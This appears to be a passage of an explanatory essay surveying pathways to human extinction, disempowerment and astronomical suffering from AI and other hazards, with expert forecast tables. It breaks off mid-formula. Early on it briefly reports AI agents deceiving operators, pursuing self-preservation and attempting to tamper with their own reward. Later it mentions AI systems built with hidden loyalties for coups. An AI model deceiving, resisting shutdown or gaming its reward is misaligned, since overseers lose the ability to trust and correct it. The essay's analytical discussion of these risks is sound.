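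*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each step in this long chain needs its own argument. Experiments that find AI systems pursuing the wrong goals do not show that such systems could acquire enough physical power to defeat an organised human response, and an AI that caused a global disaster would not necessarily cause extinction. The usefulness of power also does not mean that every capable system will seek it. These are good reasons not to conclude that AI would kill everyone just because it was more intelligent than us. They offer less reassurance about future systems, because developers keep giving AI more autonomy and more access to the outside world.

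Some evidence supports the early links. Bengio and colleagues cite work showing that AI agents can deceive people and pursue goals their operators did not specify, such as self-preservation. They also report that a leading developer saw one model try unsuccessfully to tamper with its own reward. An agent that succeeded would have a reason to protect itself, because being switched off would end the reward. But the failed attempts fall far short of a bid for lasting power, and they are not evidence that an agent could withstand a determined effort to shut it down.

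### Losing influence gradually

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with an imagined world in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals exploit household devices, surveillance has destroyed trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might survive any one of these problems, but together they leave it so fragile that a modest shock can start a chain of failures.

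Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could permanently lose influence over their civilisation without a collapse, even while the economy grew and no AI system tried to seize power. Their argument starts from why institutions serve people. Institutions do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people. Companies need workers, and since workers spend their wages, companies have reason to make what workers want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how much it can harm them.

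Suppose AI comes to do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply. A company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't, so even managers who dislike the change have to go along. Wages shrink as a share of income. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, while the companies can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation. The institutions that might have corrected one another are all going through the same change.

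Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, the milder one, people remain comfortable, perhaps on a state income, but no longer decide what the economy is for. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford to live. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the path to this second outcome, from lost jobs to lost autonomy to unmet basic needs. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen late in this chain, by controlling how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

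The process could be permanent because people would gradually lose the means of reversing it. A strike, for example, is no threat to an employer with no human workers. But this part of the argument is also the most open to doubt, because people could lose their jobs and still keep their votes, their property and the legal right to overrule machines. A government elected by the unemployed would have strong reasons to use that right. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore count disempowerment as existential only if no realistic way of restoring human influence remains. Anyone defending the scenario has to explain why voters would fail to act while they still could. The best explanation offered is that countries compete, and one that restricts AI may fall behind one that does not.

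*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. The criticism is fair, because mass unemployment could lead to unrest, or to a fall in spending that ruins the companies building AI, and either might halt the process long before it became irreversible. Mass unemployment might also lead to the kind of collapse that Kasirzadeh describes, so an interruption would not necessarily be good.

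### Stable totalitarianism

A totalitarian government tries to control nearly every part of its subjects' lives. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts a stable version of such a regime, which nobody can remove, among the existential outcomes of AI. Stability is the hard part to achieve, since the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century either fell or relaxed their control.

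In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan looked at why totalitarian regimes have not lasted. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died and their successors chose to relax control. A regime that hoped to last would therefore have to deal with foreign rivals and succession. Caplan thought technology might help it do so, for instance through better surveillance or longer lives for its leaders. He worried particularly about world government, because a regime that ruled everyone would have no freer neighbours to compete with it or set an example.

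AI could also change how such a regime comes to power. Would-be dictators have always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, who can refuse to fire. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that a small group could seize power without that cooperation if AI systems replaced soldiers and officials. The leaders of a state or a company might openly build systems that are loyal to them, someone might hide such a loyalty in systems that others deploy, or one group might have sole access to the most capable AI. Such a regime is easiest to stop before it takes power, by making sure that military and government systems obey the law and by letting outsiders inspect them, because afterwards the regime would control the inspectors.

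It is very hard for a regime to last forever, because even a small yearly risk of losing power adds up. Rulers can quarrel, or make mistakes that frightened subordinates conceal. If a regime has a one in a thousand chance of losing power each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, but less than a one in 20,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. This calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays the same. A regime that used its first century to eliminate rivals and automate its police might face a smaller risk each year, and then it could last indefinitely. The main dispute is whether AI would make that possible.

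### Errors that spoil the list

A common error is to count the same cause more than once. Two entries overlap if the same event would make both come true. If a list has separate entries for nuclear war, nuclear winter and global famine, anyone who adds up their probabilities will count a single war three times. AI makes this harder to avoid because it can contribute to several chains of events. A terrorist might use it to design a virus, and a general might use it to stage a coup. The remedy is to classify each scenario by its origin and to record separately the steps that scenarios share, such as failed harvests.

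A list can also leave out slow processes, and a sign of this is that every entry could be given a date. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's view that a true existential catastrophe is by its nature a decisive moment. A search guided by that view will miss gradual disempowerment and harm that people do not recognise while they are causing it. For example, people used asbestos widely before they knew it made them ill, and burned fossil fuels for decades before they understood the effect on the climate.

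The hardest error to correct is ignoring interactions. Hazards that are survivable separately may not be survivable together. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many planes to that one that taxiing and departing aircraft could not be kept apart as usual. A list makes this error if each scenario begins in a healthy, well-governed world. Most of the reassuring arguments above assume such a world, where somebody can detect the outbreak, trade food with the survivors or vote against the machines.

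ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins find the evidence for a direct route from climate change to extinction weak, although some researchers argue that the worst cases are dangerously underexplored. Droughts and famines caused by climate change could still make wars more likely and leave governments less able to respond to a pandemic. Climate change therefore belongs on the list mainly as a factor that weakens defences against other hazards, along with regional wars and poor international cooperation. Nobody has established whether reducing such factors does more good than working on individual hazards.

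## Listing the ways astronomical suffering could come about

We can list extinction risks by tracing how each hazard could leave nobody alive. Astronomical suffering instead requires a process that creates enormous numbers of beings who can suffer and keeps them alive in bad conditions. We therefore start with the reasons anyone would begin such a process, or fail to stop one that had begun by itself.

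*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts these risks by the role of intention. In an incidental s-risk, people or AI systems cause suffering as a side effect of pursuing something else. In an agential s-risk, they cause it on purpose. In a natural s-risk, suffering occurs and no powerful agent is involved. To find incidental and agential s-risks, one can take each large activity of a future civilisation, such as work, research, entertainment, punishment or war, and ask whether causing suffering would save resources and whether anyone would want the suffering itself. To find natural s-risks, one can ask which beings would keep suffering if nobody intervened.

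The boundary between agential and incidental suffering is not quite settled. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, counts some harm done out of indifference as agential, while Baumann counts it as incidental. Baumann's classification is more useful for choosing a remedy, because making a painless method cheaper will persuade an indifferent factory owner to switch but not a sadist.

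### Suffering as a side effect

The main precedent for incidental s-risks is factory farming. Customers want cheap meat, and farmers who give their animals more room have to charge more. Hardly anyone involved wants the animals to suffer. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, people have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970, and the number had risen to about 70 billion by 2020. Baumann considers factory farming far too small to count as an s-risk. It is good evidence that ordinary commerce can produce suffering almost nobody wants, but much weaker evidence that this could happen on an astronomical scale.

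Astronomical suffering could come about through digital workers. Engineers could develop software that does most kinds of work, and because copying it would cost almost nothing, its owners might run trillions of copies. The copies would learn faster if their designers used penalties as well as rewards, much as animals learn from pain. At some level of complexity, the copies would begin to suffer from the penalties. An owner who removed the penalties would fall behind competitors, and the copies could not leave or complain.

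The likelihood of this s-risk depends largely on how hard it is to design a capable worker that does not suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers the risk unlikely by default if such workers are very easy to design, because owners would have little reason not to do so. If it is difficult, some owners will not make the effort. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes one reason for pessimism. Some psychologists think negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing, while positive emotions lead people to play, explore and make friends, which builds skills and relationships over time. An AI that wanted obedient workers might have a use for negative emotions but little use for positive ones.

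In an essay that Sotala and Gloor discuss, Ben West gives a reason for optimism. He argues that people who cause suffering are generally "not evil, just lazy". Machines reduced the demand for slaves, and meat grown from cells might replace factory farms. If painless methods tend to become the cheapest, the desire for efficiency will eventually remove the suffering it once caused. But West accepts that the same desire could also lead to new suffering, and nobody knows whether pain would be a cheap way to control digital workers.

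Simulations run for research could cause suffering too. Bostrom discusses an AI that simulates human beings in enough detail to make them conscious, puts them in various situations to learn about psychology, and then deletes them. An AI might also simulate the evolution of life on other planets to predict what kinds of civilisation it could meet. An accurate simulation would have to include hunger, disease and predators. Entertainment could also cause suffering. Players of today's video games often kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents, which would be harmful if the opponents could feel.

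None of this would happen if whoever held power cared enough to prevent it. Sotala and Gloor suggest three reasons why a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, might not care enough. Its makers might have taught it to care only about humans. They might have failed to give it human values at all. Or it might want to fill the universe with happy lives and think any delay would lose too many of them. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10^14 potential lives. At that rate, an AI that spent one day designing painless robots would lose nearly 10^19 lives, so it might start at once with robots that suffer.

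### Whether software can suffer

Most of these scenarios require that software can be conscious. On a functionalist view, consciousness depends on how a system processes information, so a computer could in principle feel pain. On a biological view, it depends on features of living bodies that computers lack, so even a perfect simulation of a brain would feel nothing.

In 2025, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that consciousness may depend on being alive, which would make conscious software on present-day computers very unlikely. That year Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took the possibility of conscious software seriously enough to start a research programme on the welfare of its models. It also let some of them end persistently abusive conversations, while stressing that it did not know whether they had any moral status. In response to this line of thought, Mustafa Suleyman,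 the head of Microsoft's AI division, said there was no evidence of consciousness in existing systems and urged developers not to build systems that appear conscious.

The two camps still do not agree on a test for whether an AI system suffers. Asking the system does not help much, because a program trained on human writing can describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any. Researchers judge whether an animal suffers partly by scanning its brain and studying its nervous system, but these have no obvious counterpart in software.

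If software can suffer, the risk depends partly on how simple a suffering program can be. Sotala and Gloor point out that if very simple algorithms can suffer, an AI indifferent to suffering would probably create large numbers of them by accident. Such accidents would be rarer if suffering requires something specific, such as a detailed model of oneself. A reader who is sure that software cannot suffer can rule out the scenarios involving digital workers and simulations, but not those involving humans or animals. Suffering in those scenarios would usually have to spread across many planets or last a very long time to reach an astronomical scale.

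### Suffering that someone intends

Very few people want others to suffer, but those few could cause astronomical suffering if they gained enough power. Sotala and Gloor imagine that the makers of the first superintelligent AI tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If one owner in a million were a sadist, eight billion owners would include 8,000 sadists. A rule against creating suffering would stop them, so the scenario requires both a few cruel people and a failure to restrain them.

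The wish to punish is far more common than sadism. Many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is needed to reform them or deter others. A regime with this belief and sufficiently advanced medicine could keep its prisoners alive and punish them indefinitely. It would probably also have to copy their minds or rule a very large population before the total suffering became astronomical.

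Conflict can lead to deliberate suffering even when nobody enjoys it or thinks it is deserved. An extortionist might threaten to cause suffering, then carry out the threat when the victim refuses to give in. Both would rather avoid this outcome, so why they would let it happen is a question for bargaining theory. Training might also make AI systems willing to hurt others. Spite may have helped some of our ancestors compete, and if it helps AIs compete with each other, training that rewards winning could make them more spiteful without their designers intending it.

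Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, make the most detailed case about cruel people in power. They focus on four personality traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism, which involves manipulating others for one's own ends.
- Narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance.
- Psychopathy, which includes callousness and a lack of guilt.
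- Sadism, or taking pleasure in other people's pain.

These traits are dangerous because they tend to occur together. Someone who enjoys cruelty is more likely than average to want power and to be willing to lie to get it. A revolution or instability may give such a person a chance to take power. Once in charge, they can remove anyone who might restrain them. If AI also let the ruler do without soldiers who might disobey, and avoid death, perhaps through a digital copy of the ruler's mind, nobody would be left to stop the cruelty.

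The historical evidence is suggestive. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all appear to have had these traits, and Stalin gave detailed instructions for the torture of his victims. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may find it easier to see malevolence in leaders who did great harm. Extremist ideology or political instability might also explain the atrocities better than the leaders' character. They respond with examples such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, who rose within rather autocratic systems but pursued relatively beneficial policies. But a handful of well-known rulers is a poor sample, and it can't be used to separate the effect of character from that of circumstances. Althaus and Baumann also call the evidence that malevolent leaders increase wider dangers, such as war between great powers, "fairly weak".

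Keeping such people out of power is hard because the most dangerous of them are good at hiding what they are like. Psychologists have mostly studied psychopaths who were caught and imprisoned, and a clever candidate can lie on a questionnaire. Althaus and Baumann therefore propose research into tests that are hard to fake, perhaps using brain imaging. They also warn that a government could use such a test to brand its opponents as psychopaths.

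### The near miss

A near miss is an attempt to give an AI good values that almost succeeds and produces a worse outcome than a complete failure would. A complete failure could be less bad because most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. An AI that cared only about making steel might kill everyone for the raw materials, but it would have no reason to create suffering unless that helped it make steel. Even if a programming error reversed its goal, it would only destroy steel.

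Suppose that an AI has learned an accurate measure, *V*, of what people value. *V* is high when lives go well and very low when they are full of suffering. Maximising *V* would produce a good result, but if an error makes the AI maximise −*V* instead, it will seek out the states that people most want to avoid, and it will be good at finding them because it has learned so much about them.

An AI's values could cause astronomical suffering without being completely reversed. The AI might care about conscious minds but misunderstand happiness, and then create vast numbers of minds in a state that it mistakes for joy. Or it might give too much weight to a value that people once held. Sotala and Gloor mention that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might cause improper dreams, which they considered worse than the pain.

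A reversal of this kind has happened on a small scale. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an experiment in which people repeatedly chose the best of four pieces of text, and the company trained a language model to write what they preferred. The model's score had two parts. It gained a reward *r* for text that people would like, and lost points for drifting too far from the way it originally wrote, which kept its writing fluent. If *K* measures this drift and β is the weight attached to it, the model was supposed to maximise

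*r* − β*K*.

While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting. The combined effect was to maximise −*r* − β*K*, so the model wrote fluently while aiming for the worst possible ratings. The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. OpenAI suggested that a way for any rater to halt the process, like the cord that stops a Toyota production line, could have prevented it.

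The incident shows that a single mistake can turn a system that is good at pleasing people into one that is equally good at displeasing them. It also shows why near misses are worrying, because the instructions about what to avoid became a description of what to produce. But the model only wrote text, and its fault was obvious. To cause an s-risk, a similar error would have to go unnoticed until the AI was too powerful to correct. A complete reversal is probably the easiest kind of error to catch. An AI with a subtly mistaken idea of happiness might pass every test, and we can't infer from OpenAI's bug how likely that is.

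Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed never giving an AI a complete description of human values. If its goal were then reversed, the AI wouldn't pursue anything worse than death, because it would lack the information to work out what that would be. Another proposal is a simple fallback goal that takes over if the main one fails a safety check. Sotala and Gloor warn against choosing "reduce suffering" as the fallback if there are several powerful AIs, since the others could then force concessions from it by threatening to create suffering.

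### Suffering in nature

Wild animals make up the vast majority of sentient beings on Earth, and many of them die of hunger, disease or predation. If similar animals live on a great many planets, there may already be astronomical suffering that nobody caused. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that the Milky Way may contain billions of planets capable of sustaining life. Baumann still finds natural s-risks less worrying than the other kinds, because astronomers have found no life beyond Earth and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on this scale.

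If humans spread wildlife to other planets, the resulting suffering would count as incidental, because someone chose to spread it. Settlers might introduce wildlife to make a planet habitable, or people might send microbes to distant planets and leave them to evolve. The economic motive seems weak if digital minds can do most useful work. But people who love wilderness for its own sake might still want real forests and predators on other planets, and think that having them justifies the suffering.

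A civilisation that could relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets might decide not to. It might not care about these animals, might prefer to leave nature undisturbed, or might fear doing more harm than good. Better forecasting would weaken only the last reason. Reaching other planets would let humans help the animals there, but it would also let them cause incidental and agential s-risks. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) considers astronomical suffering and extinction together, partly because measures against one risk may increase another.

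### Are s-risks comparable to extinction risks?

Sotala and Gloor claim that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in both severity and probability. On severity, they argue that if some fates are worse than death for a person, some could be worse than extinction for a civilisation. In one survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most respondents regarded being unable to get out of bed, or depending on a feeding tube, as worse than death. Sotala and Gloor admit that the patients were judging imagined conditions, but some people in countries that allow euthanasia do choose to die.

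The argument about probability rests on the routes described above and on the size of future populations. By one published estimate, a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a trillion of them lived in misery, that would be 10 trillion minds, roughly a hundred times the number of humans who have ever lived. A further argument is that many things must go right for a life to go well, while one failure can ruin it, so changes that nobody steers towards human welfare are more likely to hurt than to help.

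Sotala and Gloor do not show that the *same* outcome is both about as likely and about as bad as extinction, which their claim requires. They distinguish an outcome in which a small fraction of a huge population suffers terribly from one in which miserable lives outnumber happy lives across all of future history. The first looks fairly easy to reach if the population is large enough, but many people would still prefer it to extinction. The second is at least as bad as extinction on most views, but it is much harder to reach. Sotala and Gloor give no numerical estimates, and listing possible routes doesn't show how likely an outcome is, because a route may need several unlikely steps.

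There are also reasons to expect happy lives to outnumber miserable ones. Most people want a good future for themselves and their descendants, and hardly anyone wants a bad one. Carl Shulman considers civilisations that devote some of their resources to producing pleasure, or suffering, as efficiently as possible. If both take the same resources to produce, even a slight preference for pleasure could produce more pleasure than suffering overall. Sotala and Gloor reply that the same technology would give extortionists a more powerful threat, so suffering could be astronomical even in a universe with more happiness than misery. They also observe that people who have the means to give everyone a decent life may not use them. In 2017, about 795 million people were going hungry while a third of all food was wasted.

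The Center on Long-Term Risk's own guide describes the worst s-risks as much less likely than human extinction, a more cautious view than Sotala and Gloor's. That seems right on present evidence. Working on s-risks can still make sense, because few people do and preventing the worst outcomes may be easier than securing a very good one.

### Risk factors an observer could watch

Many people think these scenarios are too speculative to act on, and Baumann concedes much of this. He presents his examples as informed guesses and thinks that together they might account for only a small fraction of the danger, since we may be unable to foresee the rest, just as scholars in the Middle Ages could not have predicted the atomic bomb. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, he therefore suggests looking for conditions that would make many scenarios more likely or more severe, much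 as doctors advise patients to stop smoking without knowing which disease it would otherwise cause.

Advanced technology is one of his risk factors, and his typology adds cruel people in power and hatred between groups. The other three factors below come from the dangers described in the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide. The warning signs are illustrative, and nobody has tested how predictive they are.

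| Risk factor | Why it matters | Signs that it is rising |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced technology | It multiplies the number of minds that one careless or cruel person could affect | Space launches get cheaper; AI runs whole businesses without staff; researchers simulate larger animal brains |
| Indifference to suffering | Nobody with power will pay to prevent it | Governments exempt new industries from animal welfare laws; AI companies stop asking whether their models can suffer |
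| Cruel people in power | They may want suffering for its own sake, and carry out threats more readily | Leaders purge former allies, abolish term limits and build personality cults |
| Hatred between groups | It makes compromise harder and revenge more attractive | Rival parties stop passing laws together; more voters say they want their opponents to suffer |
| Weak control over powerful AI | A thief or one rogue executive could take it over | Outsiders steal AI models; one person can change a system's goals without anyone else's approval |
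| Races between AI developers | Developers skip precautions against rare disasters, and their systems may be unable to bargain with each other | Companies shorten safety tests and withdraw from joint agreements |

The factors are most dangerous in combination. A cruel ruler with twentieth-century technology can do terrible harm, but only on one planet and for one lifetime. Advanced AI and spacecraft might remove both limits. Two factors rising together are therefore more worrying than a large rise in one.

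Focusing on risk factors makes the work less speculative, but it still requires predictions about the distant future. For example, persuading people to care about more kinds of beings would seem to reduce indifference, but the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that it might also lead future settlers to create more of those beings, some of whom would live miserably. One response is to concentrate on changes that could soon become irreversible, such as who controls the first very powerful AI, because their effects are less likely to fade. This only works if we can tell which irreversible states would lead to more suffering, and often we can't. The safest measures are those that would be worthwhile even if no s-risk were possible, such as keeping sadists out of high office.

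## Estimating how likely and how bad each scenario is

Some of these risk estimates have much stronger evidence behind them than others. The long fossil record lets researchers put an upper limit on the risk of natural extinction, while forecasts about AI rely on people's judgments about something that has never happened. Hardly anyone has published a numerical estimate for astronomical suffering.

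### Humanity's track record

Humanity has never died out, so we can't estimate its extinction rate by counting past extinctions. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) examines which rates are compatible with how long humanity has survived. If natural hazards give our species the same small probability μ of dying out every year, its probability of surviving for *t* years is approximately e^(−μ*t*).

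Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If μ, the annual probability of extinction from natural causes, were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. If μ were 1 in 87,000, or about 0.1% per century, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the second bound to 1 in 870,000 a year. The real rate could be far below these upper bounds. They include natural hazards that nobody has thought of, which a sum over asteroids, volcanoes and other known hazards would miss.

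Observer selection may bias this argument, because only a species that has survived can study its own past. If a species takes 200,000 years to develop science, its scientists will always find that it has survived at least that long, however dangerous those years were.

Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tested how much observer selection could bias these bounds, using several models of how a species becomes able to study its past. In the simplest model, this happens by chance and is equally likely in any year. If natural hazards were very deadly, the few species that reached this stage would mostly have done so early and would see only a short record of survival. Our long record is therefore still evidence that natural risk is low, and correcting for observer selection raises the bounds by less than a factor of two. The argument fails if species always take nearly 200,000 years to develop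 science. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors find that implausible because chance affects almost everything in biology and culture.

The same method is almost useless for new hazards. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. By the one-in-ten standard, surviving them for that long rules out only annual extinction risks above about 2.8%, which compounds to 94% over a century. Very capable AI is too new to have a track record.

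### What experts estimate now

Most of the numbers for the newer hazards come from asking experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study with 272 AI experts in late 2025, in which participants answered anonymously over several rounds and read one another's reasons before revising their answers. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause various levels of harm by late 2030, rating only the risks they knew about. The highest level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

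The experts' average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming that governments and companies take no additional measures against AI risks. It was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the concentration of power. Assuming cost-effective precautions, these averages fell to 12%, 12% and 11%. The figures are means, so a few very high answers can raise them.

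These figures are not probabilities of extinction. A single hurricane can cause more than $100 billion in damage, so an event could count as catastrophic here and leave humanity's prospects intact. The figures also can't be added up to get the probability that at least one of these catastrophes will happen, which Saeri's team did not ask about. For 18 risks with a probability of 10% each, that probability would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if they always occurred together.

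AI Impacts, a research group, asks AI researchers a question much closer to existential risk. Its *FAQ* lists surveys from 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the latest, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group invited nearly 20,000 researchers who had published in leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. It asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%.

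The median had been 5% a year earlier. Since people tend to answer in round numbers, this doubling may reflect a smaller change of opinion. The spread of answers matters more than the median. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in a December 2024 survey, apparently the same one, the median was 10%, a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less, and another quarter answered 25% or more.

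The wording of a question can greatly affect the answers. In the same AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2042, but when the question asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the extinction question in an earlier round. That question names no mechanism, so respondents can give a number without thinking of a particular chain of events.

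Estimates also depend on who answers. When organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in the 2023 round. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that expert surveys may also include too many researchers who are optimistic about how far their field will get. AI Impacts thinks it probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

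A third group of forecasts separates the danger from the speed of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of its expert panel on the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. In the "slow" scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the "rapid" one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

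| Median expert estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 was 15%, and the typical expert attributed two-thirds of the total risk to AI. The institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median expert gave it a 62% chance.

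All these forecasts depend on what the forecasters expect people to do about the danger. Some panelists gave lower estimates because they thought smaller disasters would lead governments to act before AI killed a tenth of humanity. As a reader of Hanania's essay pointed out, nobody can use such a forecast to argue against regulation, because the forecaster may have assumed the regulation would happen.

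### Older forecasts and how they have fared

The best-known estimates are in a table in Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which gives his own probabilities of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
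| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

Ord warned that any of these estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put the risk from AI anywhere from about 3% to 30%. The ranking is more informative than the numbers because he estimates the risk from human causes at more than a hundred times the risk from natural ones, and a threefold error would not reverse that order.

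In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see whether debate would bring people's estimates closer together. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They forecast alone, then argued in teams over several months. The table shows their median estimates of the risks by 2100. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

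| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The debate hardly changed anyone's mind, partly because the two groups had different starting points. Many superforecasters began with how rarely predictions of doom have come true, and wanted strong evidence before departing from that record. The record seemed less relevant to many experts, who began with the reasons AI might differ from earlier technologies. Another reason is that neither side gets any feedback for decades on a question about 2100.

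A later project by the institute suggests that misunderstanding was not the main problem. After eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics debated for eight weeks, the groups' median probabilities of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were still 20% and 0.12%. They disagreed much less about the next thousand years, giving probabilities of roughly 40% and 30% for extremely bad outcomes from AI, including some short of extinction.

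Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the people with the best short-term forecasts did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of extinction risk. The results are a reason to distrust forecasts that relied on slow AI progress, but they don't show how dangerous the faster progress is.

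### Building an estimate of an s-risk

There are hardly any systematic estimates of s-risks. Saeri's team included harm to AI systems among its 24 risks, but its definitions of harm covered only people and human institutions. Several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question, and the team left these ratings out of its main charts. The team did not directly include harm to animals.

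One can still build an estimate by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps, each given the ones before it, as with the three layers of defence against extinction. The example below uses the digital workers from the previous section, with invented inputs. The last two columns show the final answer if one input is ten times lower or ten times higher (capped at 100%).

| Step | Probability | Answer if ten times lower | Answer if ten times higher |
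|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisation runs an astronomical number of software workers | 50% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Software of that kind can suffer | 20% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| The cheapest designs cause suffering | 10% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nobody with power prevents it | 10% | 0.01% | 1% |

Multiplying the four inputs gives 0.1%, but that single figure doesn't show how much the answer changes when the inputs do. Lowering any one of them tenfold lowers the answer tenfold, but raising them has unequal effects, because the first two can't rise very far. The true answer is one in ten million if all four inputs are ten times too high, and 10% if the last two steps are certain.

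Being unsure of an input can raise the answer. Suppose the probability of the third step is equally likely to be 1% or 100%, depending on some fact about minds that nobody has discovered yet. The correct input is the average, 50.5%, which gives an answer of about 0.5%. Using 10%, because it is ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the higher one, would give only 0.1%.

The steps are also not independent. If painful designs are cheap, the people who own the workers profit from those designs and may use their wealth to block any ban. The last row therefore has to give the probability once the third step has already happened. Someone who estimates it from today's politics will probably choose too low a number.

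Splitting a scenario into more steps can also make it seem unlikely when it isn't. Ten steps that each have a 70% chance give a product of less than 3%, and it is easy to forget that other routes could lead to the same result. The remedy is to estimate the probability of each route separately and add them up, subtracting any overlap. Suppose a near miss with an AI's values adds 0.01% to the 0.1% above. If the estimate for that second route is ten times too low, the total should be 0.2% instead of 0.11%, but the same error in the main route would mean the total should be about 1%.

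Severity is even harder to estimate than probability. The previous section cited an estimate that one star could support 10^25 minds, whereas a planet might support 10^10 biological people. These figures differ by a factor of a million billion, so a tenfold error in the probability is small in comparison. Any ranking that multiplies probability by severity will mostly reflect the assumed size of future populations.

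### What it is worth to reduce a risk

The importance of a risk is its probability multiplied by how much would be lost. For extinction, the loss is the future humanity would otherwise have had, and the expected length of that future depends on the other risks humanity will face. The philosopher David Thorstad worked out the consequences of this in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022).

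In his simplest model, humanity has the same probability *r* of dying out in every century, and each century it survives is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is

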